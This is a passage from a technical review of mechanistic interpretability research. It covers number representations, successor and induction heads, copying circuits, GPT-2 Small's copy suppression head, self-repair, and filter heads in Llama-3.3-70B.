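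A repeating pattern doesn't guarantee that a model can use a number's remainder, as their LSTM showed. In their own transformer, probes scored 85 out of 100 for the last digit, 96 for the remainder after division by 2, and 64 for the remainder after division by 5. Probes for division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance. This suggests why Llama might add weekdays in base 10. If its representations of numbers carry little usable information about remainders after division by 7, it would be easier to reuse the ordinary circles and convert the sum afterwards.

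The favoured periods seem to come from the way people write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition, and those that added in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Models learned usable remainders when they added numbers of up to nine digits, split across several tokens, but not when the numbers were small enough to fit into single tokens. What the single-token models learned varied with the random seed.

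*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compares number embeddings in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The pattern of similarities between numbers was much the same across models, and more consistent than the pattern for random word pieces. All eight models also shared the same 63 strongest frequencies, though this perfect agreement is less striking because Štefánik and colleagues chose 63 as the largest number for which it holds.

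They also trained probes that treat a number as a combination of waves, and tested them on numbers left out of the training. These numbers appeared in ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and in most cases the probes recovered more than 90% of them. In the model where they compared training data, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did badly on ordinary text. This is a reason for caution about the addition research, which relies heavily on short, artificial questions.

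When they left out one weekday or month at a time, the probe recovered 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months in every model tested. The weekday or month it missed was always the first in the list, even when they reversed the order, so they attribute the misses to the probe, not the models. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

The evidence that other models add on these circles is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of it in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. In each model, a helix for the sum appears at the last token. GPT-J's wrong answers were exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time, as expected if the model got the last digit right and the tens wrong. In a blog post, Kantamneni acknowledged that the results were weaker for Llama, which may combine several methods, and that the work had not isolated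 the exact step that produces the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test months or weekdays, so the evidence that numbers and calendar words share one addition mechanism comes from a single model.

### Addition and succession

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B and the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B both use base 10 for months, even though people don't count months in tens. The head reads mod-10 features and the neurons write to a circle with a period of 10, both of which group numbers by their last digit. Stepping from August to September is the addition 8 + 1, so a model could in principle use one mechanism for both succession and addition.

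The components are quite different, though. A successor head attends to one item and always moves forward by one. The addition neurons are in an MLP layer, work at the last token, and combine a starting item with a varying offset. Swapping mod-10 features had no useful effect on weekdays in Pythia, while Llama uses its addition neurons for them. Pythia might number the days in an unexpected way, as Llama seems to, in which case any test that counts Monday as 1 would miss a base-10 code.

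None of these papers tests whether succession and addition share a mechanism. Feucht and colleagues cite *Successor Heads* only as earlier evidence of base-10 representations. In the closest experiment, Lan and colleagues removed a likely successor head and two other heads from Llama-2-7B, which made the model worse at working out future months. But those heads may only have carried the starting month to the last token, which has to happen before any MLP there can add to it.

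Two ablations in Llama-3.1-8B would be more informative. Researchers could remove the 28 neurons and check whether the model still continues "Monday, Tuesday", then remove its best successor head and check whether it can still add.

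## Induction heads, which copy arbitrary sequences

Induction heads can copy sequences of any tokens, whereas successor heads and addition neurons work only on tokens that have a place in some order. When a token A is followed by B in a text and A appears again later, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in small transformers in 2021.

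### Two heads in sequence

Copying B takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose that a text contains "lamp river" and, some way further on, "lamp" again:

1. At "river", a *previous-token head* attends one token back and writes information about "lamp" into the residual stream. The vector at "river" now records which token came before it.
2. At the second "lamp", the induction head attends to earlier positions where the recorded token matches the current one. This takes it to "river".
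3. The induction head's OV circuit copies whatever token it attends to, so the logit of "river" rises.

The match in step 2 happens in the QK circuit. The head at position *i* attends to position *j* according to a score that is roughly

$$s_{ij} \approx e(t_i)\, M\, e(t_{j-1})^{T}$$

where *e*(*t*) is the vector for token *t* and the matrix *M* combines weights from both heads. *M* gives high scores when the two tokens are the same. The score depends on the token before position *j*, and the token at *j* itself hardly matters, although that is the one the head will copy. A single head can't do this, because its score for two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and without an earlier head the vector at "river" contains nothing about "lamp". One-layer transformers therefore have no induction heads.

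This is also why the mechanism can be so general. An induction head gets the link between "lamp" and "river" from the text, whereas a successor head needs something in its weights that leads from "Monday" to "Tuesday".

Models don't all build the circuit in the same way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports evidence of another method in GPT-2. The earlier head attends from the second "lamp" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The behaviour is the same, but a researcher who looked only for previous-token heads would miss this version of the circuit.

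### Why researchers test with random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (*prefix matching*) and raise that token's logit (*copying*). Real heads do both to varying degrees, so researchers score each head.

Ordinary text would be a much weaker test. A model can continue "Barack" with "Obama" from memory, whether or not the name has appeared before. A head might also attend to any earlier word that could plausibly come next, which would often look like induction. Random tokens rule out both explanations, because the first copy is the only source of the right answer. Researchers can also keep generating new pairs of tokens that a model is unlikely to have memorised, which they can't do with weekdays, because there are so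 many possible pairs.

Heads that score high on prefix matching are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored the heads of eight small open models, and the best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. A high-scoring head may not be responsible for most of the copying, however. In Pythia-70M, ablating the best induction head reduced a measure of copying by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced it by 2.16.

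### The claim about in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic called this *in-context learning* and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models.

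"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points in training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so a typical 500th token gets about 1.5 times the probability of a typical 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same period. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

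Induction heads and in-context learning could appear at the same time without one causing the other, particularly since most of the models trained on the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The researchers also ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times, and the results suggested that almost all in-context learning in small models without MLP layers comes from induction heads.

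"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. It describes this evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, somewhat weaker for small models with MLPs, and only correlational for large models. It includes no ablations of its largest models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test but do something more abstract too. One helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the other language. Another handled made-up lines of text, each followed by a number that depended on the kinds of words in the line. At the end of "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a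 word with the current line. On such problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right places. This suggested that induction heads might match tokens by meaning as well as identity, but a few examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works that way.

### Later tests of the claim

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where a prompt contains solved examples and the model has to solve a new one. If the examples pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", the model should answer "big" with "small". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "small" isn't in the prompt.

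*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task shown in a prompt's examples. If researchers copy these outputs from a prompt about antonyms into an unrelated prompt, the model may produce an antonym. Ablations showed that function vector heads contribute more to few-shot learning than induction heads. Few heads belong to both groups, but the heads in each group tend to score fairly high on the measure used to identify the other.

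Whether induction heads or function vector heads matter more partly depends on which kind of in-context learning researchers measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that applied the same layers repeatedly. In all three, ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did. For predicting later tokens, which is closer to what Olsson and colleagues measured, induction heads came to matter more than function vector heads in the grown and looped models.

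*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested whether few-shot learning can develop without induction heads. During training, the researchers ignored the model's loss on every token that an induction circuit could have predicted, so training rewarded copying much less. The model formed fewer and weaker induction heads and did not go through the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues saw. It still learned to do few-shot tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

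These results leave induction heads with the narrower role of retrieving things in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied models' tendency to follow a repeated item with the item that came after it earlier. Removing heads with high induction scores greatly weakened this tendency and made models worse at reciting lists in order, while removing random heads did less harm.

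### A separate route for meanings

Token-by-token copying is awkward for translation, because a word may be three tokens long in one language and two in another. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models also have *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They placed such a word after a string of random tokens, then repeated the string and stopped just before the word should appear again. They copied each head's output at this point into a prompt with a different first half. A head that copies single tokens should make "w" more likely as the next token, while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. They ranked heads by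 this second effect, and ranked token induction heads separately by how much each head promoted the next token in a random sequence.

The two rankings overlapped little in all four models tested (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B). The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. Before copying "windowpane", a token induction head attends to the first token, "window", while a concept induction head attends to the last, "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

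Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group while the model completed lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but had no effect on copying nonsense. Ablating token heads made the model fail to copy nonsense, but it could still translate. The model could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, so it evidently has two ways to copy them. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

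Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text it was supposed to repeat. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" from one sentence and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop more compactly. A test that counted only exact copies would have classed these outputs as failures and would not have revealed the second route.

The concept heads' outputs also work across languages. Feucht and colleagues took these outputs from a prompt to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7B then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

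Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads might do both literal and abstract copying. The ablations show that largely separate heads do the two kinds of copying in these models, although some do a little of each. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had been token-copying heads earlier in training, but this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

### Copying common and rare tokens

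Some tokens appear far more often than others in training data, so models might copy common and rare tokens in different ways. Makou and colleagues tested this with 75 copying circuits that they extracted from Pythia models.

Each of Makou and colleagues' prompts has five random tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. All the tokens in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they appear in Pythia's training data. The researchers used only whole lower-case words and matched their lengths, which left 703 tokens in each band. A fifth group mixed the bands in proportion to their frequency. They found circuits in five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three sets of prompts for each group.

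The extraction method, ACDC, tests the connections between a model's components one at a time. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and drops the connection if the output barely changes. In the four larger models, the circuits contained about 3% to 12% of all connections and recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's connections from the full model reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero.

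At first, the circuits looked specialised. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare tokens were bigger. The circuits also transferred unequally between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of prompts from the two more common bands right, but circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7% of prompts from the rarer bands right.

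To test whether the differences between the circuits had a function, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five groups' circuits shared. They then added the connections that only one group's circuit contained, and measured how much this improved accuracy on that group and on the others. In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

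| Model | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Gain on own group | Gain on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

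Connections that looked specific to rare tokens helped nearly as much with common tokens. The extraction is also unstable. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted for the same band share only 38.5% of their connections, barely more than circuits for different bands. Yet a circuit extracted from one set of prompts worked almost as well on another set from the same band.

The connections common to all five groups, called the strict core, were not enough by themselves, particularly in Pythia-1.4B, where they reached only about 12% accuracy. A looser set, made up of connections that appeared in at least three of the five groups, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models.

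The strict core contains the components that the two-step account predicts. In Pythia-1.4B, it includes all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head, and previous-token heads are more common in it than expected by chance. Makou and colleagues also copied the internal vector at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. At the best layer in each of the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and mixing bands made almost no difference.

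The remaining advantage on a circuit's own group, 1.6 to 2.9 points, was statistically significant. It disappeared when Makou and colleagues used zero ablation for the missing connections, but zero ablation also left the larger models near chance, where a small advantage would be hard to see. With mean ablation, the advantage grew to about 7 points in two models, but it was not statistically significant in any model. The circuits may therefore be slightly specialised, but this can't explain the large structural differences.

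Makou and colleagues confirmed that their method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist, using their small two-cue transformers, which either copied from the prompt or used a memorised list. Of the ten they trained, seven learned both rules, and six of those passed the ablation test for separate components. In those six, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

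They also repeated the main analysis on subject–verb agreement, where a model has to continue a phrase such as "The dog near the cats" with "is" instead of "are". This produced another 75 circuits with the same result. Connections specific to one band helped at least 94% as much on other bands as on their own, and those that most groups shared recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, so that difference seems specific to the copying task.

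Makou and colleagues ran these circuits at the *edge level*, where only the selected connections carry their normal signals, and the strict core scored between 12% and 62%. It scored between 51% and 99% under the more permissive *source-level* evaluation, which keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections. Those scores are high enough that an incomplete circuit could be mistaken for the whole mechanism.

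Two circuits that look very different can therefore do the same computation. To show that a mechanism depends on its input, researchers need evidence that a circuit for one kind of input fails on another. Copying circuits transfer unusually well, including in the tests by Rai and colleagues.

However, the frequency study varied little except the tokens. Circuits still transferred well in Pythia-160M when Makou and colleagues removed the ten distracting tokens. But the model never predicted the target correctly when they put it before the five repeated tokens instead of after them, so its copying works for any token but only in the forward direction.

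### Induction in ordinary prose

Random tokens also make the search easy, because the current token has appeared only once before. In a novel, "the" may have appeared hundreds of times before different words, so the rule "find the earlier A and copy what followed" doesn't specify which "the" to use.

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. About 60% of their attention goes to *sinks*, such as the beginning-of-text token, which absorb attention when nothing relevant is available to a head. Classic induction, in which a head attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, accounts for only 1.7% of non-sink attention, or about 0.7% of all attention. Another 1.7% of non-sink attention goes to tokens that follow a looser match, based on a vector from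 the middle layers.

A small share of attention can still have a large effect on predictions, and Oskin did not ablate any heads to measure it. Novels also contain less exact repetition than code or legal documents. The figure does show that most attention in prose goes elsewhere, especially to nearby words.

Oskin also found that heads attend more to tokens that follow longer matches. A token gets 1.7 times the head's usual attention at that distance if the one token before it matches the current text, 3.8 times if two match, and 4.6 times if three or more do. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can combine matches of different lengths in this way. Older language models, which counted short sequences of words, used a similar method for sequences they had rarely seen.

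Oskin compared 16 heads that copy from distant occurrences of the current word with a rule that always uses the longest match. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads made a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In roughly four-fifths of those cases, the passage they copied from matched only the current word, not the word before it. For example, they helped complete "to pay the" with "coach", from "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. Besides the length of the match, the heads must be using something about the content of the scene, which a test with random tokens can't reveal.

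### Repetition with more than one cause

A model that repeats itself may not be using induction heads, at least at first. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 sentences and always took its most likely next token. In 82% of cases, it ended up repeating the same words in a loop. They then wrote a second set of prompts that contained the looping text twice, so that the model could produce the same loop by copying.

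The output was identical, but the model reached it differently. After the natural openings, it was confident in the repeated words from the start. After the copied text, its confidence began low and rose sharply around the second repetition. When Mahaut and Franzon let the model choose less likely tokens, the copied loops mostly kept their exact wording, while the natural ones often changed. Some heads promoted the loop in only one condition.

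The comparison of heads is the weaker part of this evidence because, as Makou and colleagues point out, different heads can do the same job. Mahaut and Franzon did not remove any heads to test whether these did. The differences in confidence and in response to sampling are harder to explain with a single mechanism. However, two heads promoted the loop in both conditions. After natural openings, their contribution jumped at the second repetition, when the text contained enough repetition to copy.

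## The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small

Head L10H7 of GPT-2 Small (head 7 of layer 10) does nearly the opposite of an induction head. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, this head lowers that token's score. McDougall, Conmy, Rushing, McGrath and Nanda described this behaviour in *Copy Suppression* (2023). They studied the head on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and tried to explain everything it does there, not just its role in the task where researchers first noticed it.

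### Suppressing "love" after "love and"

Without L10H7, GPT-2 Small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love". The head prevents this in three steps:

1. *Prior copying*: components in earlier layers predict that "love", which is already in the text, will come next.
2. *Attention*: at "and", L10H7 attends back to "love", because the model is currently predicting that word.
3. *Suppression*: the head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the better candidate.

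None of these steps involves "war". The head only weakens a bad guess, so the right word has to come from elsewhere in the model. In the same way, the head makes "Adobe" less likely after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the next word is "passwords".

Researchers first noticed L10H7 in the circuit for indirect object identification, and called it a "negative" head because it worked against the correct answer. After "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the correct answer is "Ann". Earlier heads copy "Ann" to the output, and L10H7 then lowers the score of "Ann", though not by enough to change the model's answer. The same operation lowers the model's loss on web text on average, although the head seems harmful when judged on this task alone.

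Olsson and colleagues had also found heads that reverse induction. When a token repeats, these heads lower the score of the token that followed it earlier. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 shows both behaviours more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. The induction test uses repeated random tokens, so the head's negative effect can't be specific to names.

### Evidence from the weights

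To find out what L10H7 writes, McDougall and colleagues used the kind of table that others have used to find successor heads. A head that suppresses whatever it attends to should have strongly negative numbers on the diagonal, where the input and output tokens are the same. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowers most. In real text, this was true in 78% of cases where the head gave a token more than a tenth of its attention. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the".

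They also made a table of where the head attends:

$$W_U \, W_{QK} \, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each row of the matrix is a token the model might be predicting, and each column is a token that might be in the text. In 95.7% of rows, the largest number was on the diagonal, so the head attends to earlier occurrences of the token being predicted.

However, GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so L10H7 might simply have been matching identical tokens. To check, the researchers replaced the vector for the predicted token with the vector representing an input token after the first MLP layer. The match became much weaker, which suggests that L10H7 responds to the token the model is predicting rather than the current input token.

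### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from L10H7 except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and replaced the output from the other tokens with averages. From each remaining token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own score. In the example, L10H7 could still attend to "love" and suppress it, but could do little else.

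They compared the model's predictions before and after using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

where each *D* is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions. If copy suppression were all the head did, the share would be 100%. The table includes other versions of the test, which changed what the researchers kept or how they measured the effect.

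| What remained of the head | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to strongly predicted tokens, with full output | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Suppression of attended tokens, with full attention | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Average size of the change in loss, up or down | 45% |
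| Attention calculated only from the predicted tokens' vectors | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

The 76.9% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method also preserves more than half of the effect of many other late heads in GPT-2 Small, though L10H7 scores higher than any of them. The 45% figure reflects many small effects that copy suppression doesn't capture. L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and these changes largely cancel out when averaged. Copy suppression explains L10H7 best where the head has the most influence, reaching 88% in the top 1% of cases by KL divergence.

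The more serious gap is in explaining how the head chooses its targets. The main test used L10H7's own attention weights, so it showed that the head attends to predicted tokens but not why. When the researchers recalculated its attention using only the predicted tokens' unembedding vectors, the explained share fell to 25%. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the project, that they had long believed these vectors were the head's main input and changed their minds only after this experiment. Something else in the residual stream also guides the head, but they don't know what it is. They also can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

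Part of the remainder is close to copy suppression. After attending to "prisons", for example, the head may suppress "prison" most. In 42% of the cases examined in real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In nine-tenths of these, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural or a capitalized version.

L10H7 therefore has one main function across a wide range of text. By contrast, succession accounted for well under half of a successor head's contribution in the Pile, although the two studies used different methods.

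### Suppressing falsehoods and facts

Researchers studying another narrow task gave the same head a different label. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), they gave models a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. A few heads, including L10H7, helped the models give the true answer by suppressing the false one. These heads may distinguish truth from falsehood, or they may suppress any word the model is about to copy.

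In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations by strengthening the attention of L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, to the answer stated in the prompt. With a fivefold increase, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 5,032 of 10,000 prompts, up from 412. But when the prompt stated the truth, the model's accuracy fell below 90% with a fivefold increase and below 70% with a tenfold one. The heads evidently suppress true answers too, as copy suppression predicts.

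Campregher and colleagues also tested nine combinations of sentence structures, and strengthening the heads produced more true answers in all of them. However, the heads don't supply the facts. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject of the sentence already contained it, but only 23% when it didn't.

### Why removing a head can do little damage

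Copy suppression also helps explain *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model compensate for a component that researchers have removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, other components must have made up the remaining 0.3.

L10H7 can compensate for removed heads without detecting any damage. If researchers remove the heads that copy "Ann" to the output, the model predicts "Ann" less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less. GPT-2 Small has three main heads that copy the correct name in the indirect object task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the compensation to L10H7 and L11H10.

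Other heads, called backup heads, respond by copying the name themselves. Gong and colleagues identified them by looking for heads whose removal matters more once the main copying heads are gone. When they removed the main heads and held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the model did much worse. The backup heads seem to use a different signal from L10H7, since removing the correct name's unembedding direction from their input has little effect on most of them.

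Self-repair is less consistent on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better after a head was removed. They estimated that layer normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, because removing a head often shrinks the residual stream and layer normalisation then scales up what remains. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is gone. This resembles copy suppression, but different neurons do it on different prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

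Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. Instead of removing an important signal all at once, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). They measured how much each later component *r* helped the model's answer, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If γ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*, which helps the answer less when the signal is strong and more when it is weak. A component that switched on only after damage would produce a bend instead of a straight line. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. A backup head that seems inactive in the intact model could also fit the line if its two terms cancel when λ is 1.

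They found similar behaviour when newer models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 later components, mostly single neurons, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. But the researchers had chosen components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. The results make it more likely that self-repair is usually a side effect of normal processing, as it is for L10H7. They don't explain the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

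### Similar heads in other models

The evidence across models is much weaker than the evidence across inputs. When McDougall and colleagues ran their attention test on GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out were among the three that most opposed the correct name in the indirect object task. They also saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the heads can't exist only to correct for a shared matrix. In larger models, they found no head that fitted the description as well as L10H7.

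Campregher and colleagues found heads in Pythia-6.9B that suppress stated facts as well as falsehoods, but the behaviour of some heads in that model depends heavily on the subject. One favours copying the false answer when the answer is a place, and the true one when it is a language. In GPT-2, the most influential heads vary in strength, but each favours the same answer, true or false, across subjects. Heads that suppress copied words therefore appear in several models, but only L10H7 has a detailed explanation that researchers have tested on general text.

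Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads appear at similar points in training in Pythia models of different sizes. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that early in training, before suppression develops, Pythia models go through a period when they prefer the repeated name to the correct one in the indirect object task. After 2,000 steps, Pythia-160M favoured the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text were still improving.

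At that point, several heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, it gave that mention 85%. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this head's final weights into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap between the early model's preference and the finished model's. Equivalent transplants closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B.

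This order fits one explanation McDougall and colleagues suggested for copy suppression heads, that models first learn to copy too readily and then learn to correct it. Dahiya and Blondin also saw suppression develop late in two separately trained GPT-2 models, though in different heads. They don't claim that all these models share a circuit, and the suppressing heads they found may not work like L10H7. In the finished Pythia models, those heads lower the score of the repeated, wrong name, whereas L10H7 lowers the score of the correct name because earlier heads are predicting it.

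## Filter heads, which pick the list items that fit a description

Filter heads can attend to any word that fits a description, whereas the copy suppression head attends to earlier copies of the word the model is about to predict. When a prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and then asks for the fruit, filter heads attend to "Peach". Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, named them after the filter function, which programmers use to select the list items that pass a test. They mainly studied Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they call Llama-70B.

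A filter head generalizes across inputs through how it selects where to attend, while a successor head does so through what its OV circuit writes.

### Queries and keys

A head's QK circuit works with two vectors at each position. It multiplies the residual stream $x_i$ by one matrix to get a *query* and by another to get a *key*:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K$$

The attention that position *i* gives to an earlier position *j* depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*:

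$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a reasonable range. Suppose that at the end of the prompt the scaled score is 4 for "Peach" and 0 for each of the other four items. Since exp(4) is about 55, "Peach" gets 55/59, or about 93%, of the attention that goes to the list.

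In this prompt the list comes before the question, and a transformer reads from left to right, so the items' keys cannot depend on the question. If a head attends to the peach when the question is about fruit and to the bus when it is about vehicles, the difference must come from the query.

### Moving a query from one prompt to another

Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. In the first, the model has to find the fruit among a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance. In the second, it has to find the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone. Head 19 of layer 35 attends to "Cherry" in the first prompt and "Scooter" in the second. The researchers then ran the vehicle prompt but replaced the head's query with the one from the last token of the fruit prompt. This made the head attend to "Peach" instead of "Scooter".

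The fruit prompt contains no peach, and the vehicle prompt doesn't mention fruit. So the query must have carried something like the test "is it a fruit?", which the head applied to a new list.

Changing one head's attention often isn't enough to change the model's answer. The other filter heads still have queries for "vehicle", and later components may compensate, as they do in self-repair. To find a group of heads that can change the answer together, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a mask with one value for each head in the model, 1 if they replace its query and 0 if they don't:

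$$q_h \leftarrow m_h\, q_h^{\text{source}} + (1 - m_h)\, q_h^{\text{destination}}$$

Training looks for the mask that minimises

$$-\ell(\text{target}) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c \ne \text{target}} \ell(c) + \lambda \sum_h m_h$$

where ℓ is an item's logit, *n* is the number of items in the destination list, and the target is the item that answers the source prompt's question. In the example, this rewards a mask for raising the logit of "Peach" and lowering the others. The last term is a penalty for each head selected. With λ set to 0.02, the search chose 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. Most are in the middle of the model's 80 layers. Head 35.19 raises the target's logit by about 3.5 on its own, but most of the others raise it by less than 0.1.

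The *causality* score measures the combined effect of the selected heads as the share of trials in which the patched model gives the target a higher probability than any other item in the list. The 79 heads scored 0.863 on 512 trials in which the unpatched model answered correctly. The same number of random heads scored 0.00, because the model kept its original answer. The source answer, the original answer and the target were always three different items, so a patch that only copied "Cherry" would not count as a success.

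The queries carry some unwanted information about the answer's position. When a patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item at the same position as the source prompt's answer. Averaging the queries from several versions of the source prompt, each with the answer in a different position, raised causality by 7 to 10 points. The main results use these averaged queries.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

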